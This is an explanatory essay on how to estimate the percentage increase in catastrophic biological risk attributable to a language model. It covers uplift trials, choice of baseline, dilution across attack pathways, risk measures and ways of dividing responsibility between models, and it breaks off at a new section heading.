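# Measuring the percentage increase in catastrophic biological risk attributable to a language model

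## Why anyone wants a percentage, and what stands in the way

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many questions about biology as well as specialists do. This makes them useful in research and medicine, but it may also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. Since 2023, many of the companies that build these models have committed to testing for this danger. The tests produce scores, but a company board or a government needs to know how much more likely a catastrophe becomes once people can use the model. Researchers in biosecurity, forecasting and risk analysis have begun trying to estimate that increase from the scores.

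A percentage seems like the natural way to express how much a language model adds to catastrophic biological risk. For example, a rule could require a developer to add safeguards to any model that brings "a 20 percent increase in overall attack risk". This rule is hypothetical, and no published policy is known to contain it. A footnote in the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, does give a similar figure. It offers a proportional increase of 50 percent or more in the likelihood of global catastrophe as an example of a "very large" increase, but it concerns sabotage by AI systems, not biology.

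In the imagined rule, overall risk means the yearly probability of a catastrophic biological attack by any actor and any route. (It could also mean the expected yearly deaths from such attacks, which can change by a different percentage.) The rule compares this with a baseline, the risk without the model's contribution. Suppose the baseline is 0.30 percent a year and the model raises it to 0.36 percent. The risk has grown by a fifth, so the rule applies, although the absolute increase is only 0.06 percentage points. Both numbers are invented, and much of the difficulty is in replacing them with real ones.

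The baseline is the risk there would have been if the company had not released the model. Once the model is released, nobody can observe that scenario, which researchers call the counterfactual. In it, people would still search the web, read textbooks, or use another company's model.

Risk also comes from different pathways, each a combination of actor, kind of weapon and route to harm. A lone actor who causes an epidemic is one pathway, and a state weapons programme is another. A model might help the lone actor a great deal and the state hardly at all, and overall risk is the sum across pathways.

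### From a test score to a death toll

The companies mostly try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than the same person could do with other tools. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ask whether access to a model materially increases a non-expert's ability relative to public tools alone (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Since one person cannot do a task for the first time twice, experimenters run an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the two groups.

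Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for part of a hypothetical weapons effort. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those from the group with the newest model scored much higher and contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic chose the internet as the control because it is the alternative people can most easily reach. A model's high exam score would not have shown how much the model helps people, because they may fail to get what it knows out of it, or could have looked it up anyway.

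Estimating the percentage takes three inferences: from a model's test score to the performance of people who use the model, from their performance to the probability of an attack, and from the attack to deaths. At each step, the evidence may not support the conclusion.

A model's exam score can differ widely from how much it helps people in a laboratory. In early 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced a test of practical laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Yet when the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices real laboratory tasks, some with a mid-2025 model and some with only the internet, it found no significant benefit from the model. A risk estimate based on the exam result alone would have assumed a benefit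 that the trial did not find. The null result could just as easily lead to an underestimate, because it may not hold for current systems. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, which 2026 models do less often.

The link from performance to attack probability is harder to see because experiments leave so much of it out. Somebody has to want to cause a catastrophe, have the money and time, complete every stage of the work and avoid being stopped. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks remain extremely rare, so a lack of skill is evidently only one of the things preventing them.

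Uplift and risk are only loosely connected. If lone actors account for a tenth of the invented baseline, they contribute 0.03 of the 0.30 percentage points. If a model then doubles their chance of getting through the one stage that a trial measured, and nothing else changes, the risk on that pathway doubles to 0.06 points and overall risk rises from 0.30 to 0.33 percent. A 100 percent improvement in the trial therefore produces a 10 percent increase in overall risk. For a 20 percent increase, the model would have to triple the success rate. But if the model only doubles the success rate and the prospect of success also tempts twice as many people to try, the pathway's risk quadruples and overall risk reaches 0.39 percent, an increase of 30 percent. A trial with law-abiding volunteers cannot measure how many more people would try.

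The last link, from attack to deaths, matters because a model can make attacks deadlier without making them more likely. A percentage based only on the probability of an attack would then be zero even though expected deaths had risen.

A few people have tried to estimate the whole chain, from a model's capabilities to the resulting harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the non-profit GovAI, estimates that the yearly probability of a lone actor causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if future models crossed certain thresholds and nobody added mitigations. Righetti says that this is one narrow pathway and that others need their own analysis, so even if one accepts all his figures, they don't give a percentage for overall risk.

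### What people would do with the number

The most immediate use of a percentage is to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers now publish safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes as levels of ability at which a model may require more scrutiny or protection. These thresholds are stated in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for systems able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use biological weapons. The company recommends that developers who reach it argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Two readers can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about what "significantly" means, and a percentage would replace that word with a number.

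Without a percentage, the decision to strengthen safeguards depends on uncertainty about the risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as summarised in its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, required stronger safeguards when a model reached a threshold and also when the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Claude Opus 4 came under stricter protection in May 2025 for the second reason. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic did not claim to know that the model was dangerous, only that it could not rule the danger out. That is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it does not show whether the safeguards averted a large risk or a tiny one.

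Filters that block dangerous questions can also block legitimate researchers, and Kaplan told Perrigo that the company really did not want to affect its customers. Governments also have budgets to consider. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom is putting £100 million of public money into an AI Biosecurity Lab. Decision-makers need to know how much harm the money or inconvenience prevents, and a relative increase alone is of little use for this. An increase of 20 percent means 10 more expected deaths a year if the baseline is 50, but 1,000 more if it is 5,000. Righetti offers his estimates partly so that decision-makers can better weigh the benefits of further safeguards against their drawbacks before a commercial release.

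People also want to compare a new model with its predecessor, or one company's model with another's, and verbal ratings are poorly suited to this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 called the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel kinds low, with substantial uncertainty. By August the company had raised a different rating, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can't tell from the words alone whether a change like that means a 20 percent increase in risk or a tenfold one.

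### What stands in the way

There is almost no historical record of catastrophic biological events. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, whereas people who study cyberattacks have a huge sample of successes and failures. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is even what holds people back. Those few cases include attacks of every size. The deadliest in modern American history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people, far too few to count as a catastrophe here. At a rate of 0.30 percent a year, the average wait for a catastrophe would be more than three centuries, so no one will ever learn the baseline by counting events. Intelligence agencies also have secret information about would-be attackers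 that developers lack.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) stated that nobody could yet quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics, so estimates have to rely on judgement. A survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), asked 272 researchers about AI catastrophes, defined as events causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. They gave a 12 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to one by 2030. That figure covers all AI systems together and kinds of harm well beyond biology, and it gives no before-and-after comparison for any one model, so it can't be used to calculate a percentage increase.

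There is also disagreement about what to compare the model with, even within one company's documents. Anthropic's trials compare Claude with the internet. Its safeguards report, in a footnote, measures harm against a world where attackers have only the tools of 2023. Its *Risk Report* uses "marginal" risk to mean the risk Anthropic's systems add beyond that from other developers' systems. Each baseline has a purpose, but they can give the same model very different percentages. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, Anthropic's may add almost nothing by the *Risk Report*'s standard and a great deal by the other two.

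The tests also cover little of the chain of steps that leads to an attack. A written plan is some way short of a working weapon, and Anthropic itself calls text-based trials imperfect proxies that leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says more generally that existing evaluations arguably miss important physical bottlenecks, and that developers disclose so little about most evaluations that outsiders cannot tell what they measure. Even a clear result on the part that is tested is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* ends its report of an early trial by calling for more work on what score would amount to a meaningful increase in risk.

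Specialists draw opposite conclusions from this. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the literature, found much of it speculative or methodologically immature, and concluded that the models available then posed no immediate risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that flawed assessments create a false sense of security, in part because assessors rely too heavily on the idea that the need for hands-on skill will stop novices. The 2024 conclusion about risk is out of date because it covered older models. The paper's criticism of the methods is less dated, and Brent and McKelvey share some of it. But a weak test is poor evidence of either danger or safety, and neither paper's argument provides a percentage.

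Anyone who wants to produce the 20 percent figure, or judge someone else's, therefore has to follow several steps in order, because each uses the result of the one before. The first is to state exactly what increases, whose attacks count and over what period. The second is to choose a comparison world, and the third is to estimate the baseline in that world. Trials can then measure how much the model helps people, and experts and forecasters have to estimate any inputs that no one has measured. Some analysts combine these inputs in a risk model, a formula that breaks an attack into stages and gives each a probability. The last step is to ask whether the resulting range is narrow enough to distinguish a 20 percent increase from none and, if it is too wide, what other grounds to use for decisions about safeguards.

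## Stating exactly what is supposed to increase

The phrase "a 20 percent increase in overall attack risk" has no definite meaning until someone specifies five things: the harm floor (the minimum number of deaths that makes an attack catastrophic); the period; the actors and pathways included; whether "risk" means the probability of an attack or the expected number of deaths; and whether the 20 percent is relative or absolute. Published estimates differ on several of these, and the differences are easy to miss because the numbers look alike.

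### Which harms, in which years, from whom

Righetti's study for GovAI counts a transmissible disease as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths (deaths beyond the usual number) within three years. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biologists, biosecurity specialists and skilled forecasters, sets the threshold at more than 100,000 deaths. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the same institute in which an outbreak that killed fewer people could still qualify if it caused $1 trillion in damages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of biological catastrophes that kill 1, 10 or 100 percent of humanity. One percent is about 80 million people, 800 times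 the institute's threshold.

A higher floor gives a lower baseline, since every attack that kills more than 100,000 people also kills more than 10,000. The effect on the percentage increase is harder to predict. It shrinks if the model mostly helps with attacks that kill tens of thousands, and grows if the model mostly helps with the very worst attacks. The choice between 10,000 and 100,000 probably matters little for Righetti's estimate. His range for the deaths in a single epidemic starts at 100,000, so most of the epidemics he has in mind would exceed both floors.

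An analyst has to specify both the period in which the attack begins and how long afterwards to count deaths. Righetti counts deaths over three years. For the start of the attack, he estimates a risk per year, the institute asked about 2028, and the forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* run to 2100. Converting between these periods is simple if the risk is the same every year. The paper converts a 3.65 percent probability by 2100 into a yearly one by taking the 77th root of 96.35 percent, the chance of getting through all 77 years from 2023 without the event. The result is 99.95 percent, so the yearly risk is about 0.05 percent.

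That assumption is doubtful for a new model, because its effect may not last. Suppose the model raises the yearly risk from 0.30 to 0.36 percent for two years, then everyone switches to something else and the risk returns to 0.30 percent. The risk over a decade is then about 3.08 percent with the model and 2.96 percent without it. The model has raised annual risk by 20 percent for those two years, but ten-year risk by about 4 percent.

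Righetti limits the actors to individuals and groups of up to five people who are not directed by a state or a terrorist organisation. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to build weapons of mass destruction, because more than five of its members worked on them. The institute's question is much broader and covers any "human-caused" epidemic. In the later survey, Parry and colleagues explain that this term includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. If accidents made up half of the forecast risk and the model did not affect them, a 20 percent rise in the risk of attack would raise the forecast by 10 percent.

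### Three ways to state one change

Call the risk without the model R0 and the risk with it R1, and let RR, the risk ratio, be R1 divided by R0. Then:

- relative increase = (R1 − R0) / R0 = RR − 1
- absolute increase = R1 − R0
- attributable fraction = (R1 − R0) / R1 = (RR − 1) / RR

In the invented example, the risk rises by 20 percent, from 0.30 to 0.36 percent, so RR is 1.2. The attributable fraction is the share of the higher risk that would disappear without the model. Here it is 0.2 divided by 1.2, or one sixth. Over a very long time, there would be six attacks with the model for every five without it, so one attack in six is attributable to the model.

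The relative increase and the attributable fraction are both percentages, but the gap between them widens as the risk ratio grows. If a model doubles the risk, the relative increase is 100 percent and the attributable fraction is 50 percent. If it triples the risk, they are 200 percent and about 67 percent. The relative increase has no upper limit, but the attributable fraction stays below 100 percent unless the baseline risk is zero. Someone who reads "50 percent of the risk is due to the model" as "the model raised the risk by 50 percent" understates the increase by half.

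The terms for increases in risk can also be ambiguous. In epidemiology, where these measures come from, "attributable risk" can mean the absolute difference between the rates in exposed and unexposed people, as it does in *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution*, while "attributable fraction" means a share. Everyday phrases can be misread too. Parry and colleagues describe a rise in forecast risk from 0.3 to 0.7 percent as a "two-fold risk increase", meaning that the risk roughly doubled, but a literal-minded reader could think that twice the original risk was added, which would triple it. Giving the risk both before and after the increase avoids this problem.

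"One attack in six" means that without the model there would have been five attacks in the period instead of six. An investigator looking at one particular attack cannot conclude from this that the chance the model contributed is one in six, because the model may also have played a part in some of the other five, if the attackers used it but would have managed without it a little later. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes this confusion as a common fallacy. In 1988 the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins showed that the fraction their colleagues usually estimate is in most cases smaller than the share of cases in which the exposure played a causal part, as *Causal models in epidemiology* recounts.

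Timing accounts for much of the gap. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes people who would have fallen ill at the same moment without the exposure from those who would have fallen ill later in the study period. Similarly, if a model allows someone to attack in 2028 who would otherwise have attacked in 2031, it is correct to say both that the model adds one attack in 2028 and that it adds none over a ten-year period that includes both years.

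### How a large increase on one pathway becomes a small one overall

Most evidence about language models concerns a single kind of actor, usually someone with little training, but the percentage is supposed to cover everyone. A short formula connects the two. Suppose that a pathway holds a share s of the baseline risk and that the model multiplies the risk on that pathway by m. Its contribution grows from s to s × m, so it adds s × (m − 1) to the total. Adding up all the pathways gives the dilution rule:

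relative increase in overall risk = sum over all pathways of s(m − 1)

A pathway that the model does not affect has an m of 1 and adds nothing. If the model helps defenders more than attackers on a pathway, m falls below 1 and its term becomes negative. The rule is exact for expected deaths. It is approximate for the probability of at least one attack, because simple addition counts a year with two attacks twice, but the error is tiny when the yearly risk is well below 1 percent.

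For one pathway to raise total risk by 20 percent on its own, the risk from that pathway must be multiplied by m = 1 + 0.20/s, where s is its share of the total. The risk from lone actors would have to triple if they accounted for 10 percent of the total, and quintuple if they accounted for 5 percent, but a 40 percent increase would be enough if they accounted for half. Smaller effects on several pathways can also add up. For example, lone actors might account for 10 percent of the total, organised groups for 30 percent and states for 60 percent. If the model doubles the risk from lone actors, raises the risk from organised groups by 30 percent and raises the risk from states by 2 percent, overall risk rises by 10 + 9 + 1.2 = 20.2 percent.

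Public health researchers see the same dilution when they move from exposed people to a whole population. The crude estimate of the attributable fraction in *Public Health Impact of Extremely Low-Frequency Electromagnetic Fields* requires both the strength of the exposure's effect on the disease and the proportion of the population exposed. If few people are exposed, even a strong effect may account for very few of the cases.

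Nobody has measured the shares of risk that the rule requires. Righetti suggests that his estimate, because it covers only less-resourced actors, might be better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from future AI systems of a given ability. That is reasonable for the absolute increase, provided the models do not reduce risk elsewhere, but not for the percentage increase. He estimates that the risk on his pathway could rise about sevenfold. If that pathway accounted for only 1 percent of all risk and nothing else changed, total risk would rise by about 6 percent.

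Dividing one published baseline by another doesn't give lone actors' share of the risk. Righetti puts the yearly risk of a lone-actor epidemic at 0.15 percent before any help from AI, and the median expert in the institute's survey put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent. Dividing the first by the second would imply that lone actors account for half the risk, so a sevenfold rise on their pathway would quadruple the total. But the first figure uses a lower minimum level of harm, the second includes accidents, and different people made the two judgements.

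The rule fails in one case, when a model makes possible a kind of attack that nobody could have carried out before. That pathway's share of the baseline is zero, and zero multiplied by any m is still zero, so the analyst has to add the new risk directly. For example, a new pathway with a risk of 0.03 percent a year increases a baseline of 0.30 percent a year by 10 percent. This case matters for models that extend what the most skilled people can do. Righetti distinguishes that possibility from the spread of known skills to more people and mostly leaves it aside.

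### Why deaths and probability can move differently

Epidemics vary enormously in size. Righetti's range for deaths from an attack that succeeds in starting one runs from 100,000 to 10 million. When a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events account for most of the total, the probability of an attack and the expected number of deaths can move in different directions.

In an invented example, the yearly risk of an attack killing more than 10,000 people is 0.30 percent. Nine in ten of these attacks kill 20,000 people, and the rest kill 5 million. Expected deaths are then 1,554 a year, of which 1,500 come from the large attacks. Language model A makes the smaller attacks more common without changing the frequency of the large ones. Language model B leaves the total number of attacks unchanged but turns some of the smaller attacks into large ones, raising the share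 of large attacks from 10 to 12 percent.

| Quantity | Baseline | With Model A | With Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of an attack killing more than 10,000 | 0.30% | 0.36% (+20%) | 0.30% (no change) |
| Yearly probability of an attack killing more than 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% (no change) | 0.036% (+20%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,554 | 1,566 (+0.8%) | 1,853 (+19%) |

A rule that required safeguards at "a 20 percent increase in risk" would apply to Model A but not Model B if the regulator chose the lower floor, and the reverse if it chose the higher one. Expected deaths are much closer to what most people care about and need no floor, but they depend heavily on the size of the rarest attacks, about which there is the least evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends mapping the likelihood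 of intolerable outcomes to levels of severity. Reporting the probability at two or three floors, along with expected deaths, would do this for a language model.

Righetti gives both quantities for his pathway. In his main scenario they rise by the same factor, about seven, because he assumes that the model makes epidemics more likely but not deadlier.

Heavy tails also make it important to say whether a figure is a median or a mean. Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year is the median of a range of estimates whose 5th and 95th percentiles are 146 and 35,000. Even if every estimate were as low as these percentiles allow, the mean would be about 2,700. Two analysts with identical beliefs could therefore publish different baselines, and different percentages, because one reported a median and the other a mean.

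### "Doubling or tripling the likelihood of success"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei writes that, as of mid-2025, the company's measurements showed that language models might already be giving substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". That would be a relative increase of 100 or 200 percent in a probability, not in deaths. But Amodei does not say what the success is in, for whom, or compared with what.

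If Amodei means separate parts of the work, as "several relevant areas" suggests, the effect on the whole could be much larger than a doubling. Someone whose chance of completing each of two successive stages doubles becomes four times as likely to complete both. But he is replying to sceptics who said that models could not help with the process from end to end, so he may mean the whole process of producing a weapon. Even then, producing a weapon does not guarantee that it will kill 10,000 people, let alone 100,000.

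The nearest published measurement comes from a plan-writing trial in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The trial compared groups of eight to ten people. Those who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. This is a ratio of average scores, and a plan that scores 63 percent does not have a 63 percent chance of working. Every participant in both groups made critical failures. If success had meant a plan without any, both groups would have had a success rate of zero, and the ratio would have been undefined.

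Amodei may have meant something else. Anthropic also estimates how often people would complete the whole process with and without a language model. In the system card, it mentions a probabilistic model for translating test results into real-world uplift, but says it is unsure how they translate. The essay does not identify the measurements behind the claim, so it is unclear which quantity Amodei meant.

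The possible readings lead to very different percentages. If a model doubles or triples every attacker's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the number of attempts stays the same, overall risk rises by 100 to 200 percent. If it does so only for lone actors, and they account for a tenth of the risk, the dilution rule gives a rise of 10 to 20 percent. If the claim is about marks for written plans, we can't derive a percentage without also judging how marks relate to attacks. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed made such a judgement about laboratory work, and their median estimate of the risk only slightly more than doubled when they imagined a trial in which models made novices five times as successful.

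None of this makes Amodei's sentence wrong. He hedges it twice, uses it to explain why Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, and then discusses whether people able to attack would want to. But it would be a mistake to quote the sentence as an estimate that models have doubled or tripled the risk of a biological catastrophe.

A claim about overall risk has to be longer to avoid these ambiguities. The example below uses invented numbers. Anyone copying it should replace them with their own median estimates and label them as median estimates. A second sentence could give expected deaths in the same way.

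> Model X, with its safeguards in place, raises the probability of at least one catastrophic biological attack beginning in 2027 from 0.30 percent to 0.36 percent, an absolute increase of 0.06 percentage points and a relative increase of 20 percent. A catastrophic biological attack is a deliberate attack, by any actor and through any pathway, that kills more than 100,000 people within three years. The 0.30 percent baseline is the probability if the developer had not released Model X and people had used the other tools available to them.

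## Choosing the world to compare with

How much Model X adds to the risk depends heavily on which tools would-be attackers would have without it. In the invented example below, the risk with Model X stays at 0.36 percent a year, and only the comparison world changes.

| Best tools in the comparison world | Yearly risk there | Absolute increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet, with no language models | 0.20% | 0.16 points | 80% |
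| The language models of 2023 | 0.24% | 0.12 points | 50% |
| The developer's previous model | 0.27% | 0.09 points | 33% |
| Everything rivals and open-weight developers now offer | 0.30% | 0.06 points | 20% |

Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download. If a rival released an equally capable model, the 20 percent in the bottom row would fall to zero even though Model X had not changed, and the other three figures would stay the same. The bottom row is also the only one that describes a choice somebody can make, because a developer can decline to release Model X, but nobody can return to a world without language models or recall every model since 2023.

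### Which baselines developers use

The earliest research on chatbots and biological weapons had no baseline. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes a 2023 study in which small groups of students without scientific training used language models to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that the models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but they had no group working without a model for comparison. The RAND Corporation then ran a similar exercise with 45 people, some of whom had only the internet. The plans of those who also had a language model did not score significantly higher. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so only their difference in method is still relevant.

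Trials still commonly use the internet as a baseline, but that baseline changes over time. Search engines now place AI-written answers above their links, so a group with "only the internet" may be using a language model unless the experimenter prevents it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used fixed years as baselines in their safety documents. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. One of OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and no frontier AI. Meta's framework partly informed these criteria, according to a footnote.

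In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic used the tools of 2023 as the baseline. Its current policy, from July 2026, gives "the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of a baseline for novel weapons, where the question is whether a model can replace scarce expert knowledge. The policy gives no year in its threshold for known kinds of weapons, so it is unclear what a model has to be "significantly" more helpful than.

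The difference between the two baseline years matters because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came out in March 2023. Help an attacker could have had from GPT-4 therefore counts as an increase against OpenAI's baseline but not against Anthropic's. OpenAI's baseline year may also change soon. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it because of a model's cyberattack abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

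Anyone using a fixed year as the baseline should also say what is held constant. Biotechnology has changed since 2021 for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so an analyst who simply compares the risk in 2021 with the risk in 2027 attributes the effects of all those changes to the model. It is better to compare today's world with an otherwise identical one in which AI models stopped improving at the earlier date. Anthropic's 2026 footnote comes close to this.

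Developers also compare a model with their own earlier ones, mostly to decide whether they need to reassess its risks. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly. OpenAI applies its framework to incremental updates if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. Comparing with the previous model makes sense for this purpose because the company already has an assessment to update, but it is less useful for measuring risk. A developer that has fallen behind its rivals could report a large increase over its own last model without giving attackers anything they can't already get elsewhere.

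### The argument for marginal risk

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* defines marginal risk as the increase in risk a model brings relative to existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had used the term earlier in 2024. The reasoning is that restricting a model makes sense only if doing so changes what attackers can do. If they can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model prevents no attacks, and society loses whatever good it would have done.

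In January 2024 the United States' National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon because they provided no new information beyond what was on the internet. That reason is not enough, because a model could contain nothing new and still help someone by finding the relevant information, explaining it and correcting mistakes.

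Anthropic gives another reason to consider what rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy listed the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

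Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because a rival that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards. Raman and colleagues point out that no one can do either effectively once a developer has released a model's weights. An analyst who counts every rival product as unavoidable therefore assumes that nobody will ever withdraw or restrict any of them.

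### How the baseline ratchets upward

If each developer measures only its model's marginal risk, the increase over the level just before release, total risk can grow well past the limit that every developer meets. Suppose the limit is 20 percent and ten companies release models one after another, each raising overall risk by 7 percent over the level before its release. After ten releases, the risk is 1.07^10, or about 1.97, times the original. A starting risk of 0.30 percent a year would become 0.59 percent. Measured from the starting point, the increase passes 20 percent at the third release. If each model added 19 percent, still within the limit, the risk would grow to almost six times the original.

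Raman and colleagues make this objection in general terms. They accept that comparing a new model with others on the market can be valuable, but warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. They are firmest about open-weight models, and say that releasing one should never depend on a comparison with the previous open-weight release. Each such release permanently raises the baseline that the next developer can cite.

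Measurement can make the ratchet worse. Raman and colleagues recommend looking for "substantial" increases, by which they mean anything greater than detectable. If the trials are too small to detect a 7 percent increase, all ten companies could honestly report finding no substantial increase.

A defender of marginal risk could correctly reply that the tenth company added only 7 percent, since the risk would have been 0.55 percent instead of 0.59 if it alone had held back. The ratchet is therefore an objection to a rule based only on the latest step, not to measuring that step. It would also be odd to attribute the whole doubling of the risk to the tenth company's model.

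Both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of this argument. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If all developers followed this last condition, none could make its safeguards weaker than another's. But if one company ignores it and keeps weakening its safeguards, OpenAI could keep weakening its own, as long as they remained more protective than that company's.

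Anthropic's restrictions mostly require disclosure and approval, and don't limit how far the total risk may rise. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it has to describe how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk "in absolute terms", even if its marginal contribution is small. Absolute risk here means the whole risk the model poses after safeguards, whatever other companies are doing, rather than an absolute increase in percentage points.

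### Dividing the blame between two models

Total risk can rise even when each model's measured contribution is zero. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, A and B. Overall risk is 0.3 percent a year if neither is available and 0.6 percent if either or both are, because an attacker needs only one. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing, since the risk would still be 0.6 percent without it, even though the two models together have doubled the risk.

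There are several ways to attribute the increase, and they give quite different answers. In the table, A arrives before B.

| Method | Increase due to A | Increase due to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for: remove this model and leave the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed year: add this model alone to the earlier world | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| First-mover: count what each added on arrival | 0.3 points | 0 | 0.3 points |
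| Shapley: average over both orders of arrival | 0.15 points | 0.15 points | 0.3 points |

The Shapley method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation, averages what each model adds across every possible order. A adds 0.3 percentage points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average is 0.15 points. The same is true of B. Relative to the original 0.3 percent, each model is responsible for an increase of 50 percent, and the two shares add up to the full doubling.

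But-for attribution errs in the opposite direction when two systems are dangerous only in combination. For example, the risk might stay at 0.3 percent with a chatbot alone or a specialised biological design tool alone, but rise to 0.6 percent when attackers have both. Removing either system would eliminate the whole increase, so but-for attribution assigns 0.3 percentage points to each, and the sum is twice the real change. The first-mover method assigns the whole increase to whichever system arrived second, while the Shapley method again splits it evenly.

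This makes the Shapley method attractive for dividing responsibility, for instance if governments wanted developers to pay for biodefence in proportion to the risk they had created. But it would be a poor trigger for safeguards. With six equivalent models instead of two, each one's share would be 0.05 points, an increase of about 17 percent, so all six would fall below a 20 percent threshold even though together they had doubled the risk.

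A company deciding alone needs the but-for figure, because that is what its decision changes. A government that can make a rule for both companies needs to compare the risk with both models to the risk with neither, and its rule could halve the risk. Some of Anthropic's commitments are meant to bring companies closer to the government's position. For its most advanced models, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding its competitors' overall risk reduction if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. In the example, each company would then act as if its choice also affected the other's.

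Even the but-for figure depends on timing. If B would have come out six months after A in any case, the first year without A would have had six months at each level of risk, for a total of 0.45 percent. A's release therefore adds 0.15 percentage points in that year, a relative increase of 33 percent, and adds nothing afterwards. An analyst who assumes that someone else would have released a similar model anyway should state when that release would have happened.

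B's release also makes the risk harder to reverse, which its but-for figure of zero doesn't measure. While A was the only such model, its developer could have returned the risk to 0.3 percent by withdrawing it. Once B is available, neither company can do this alone, and if B has open weights, they can't do it together either. A calculation over ten years could include this effect, but only if the analyst estimated the chance that A's developer would have withdrawn or restricted its model.

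### The model with and without its safeguards

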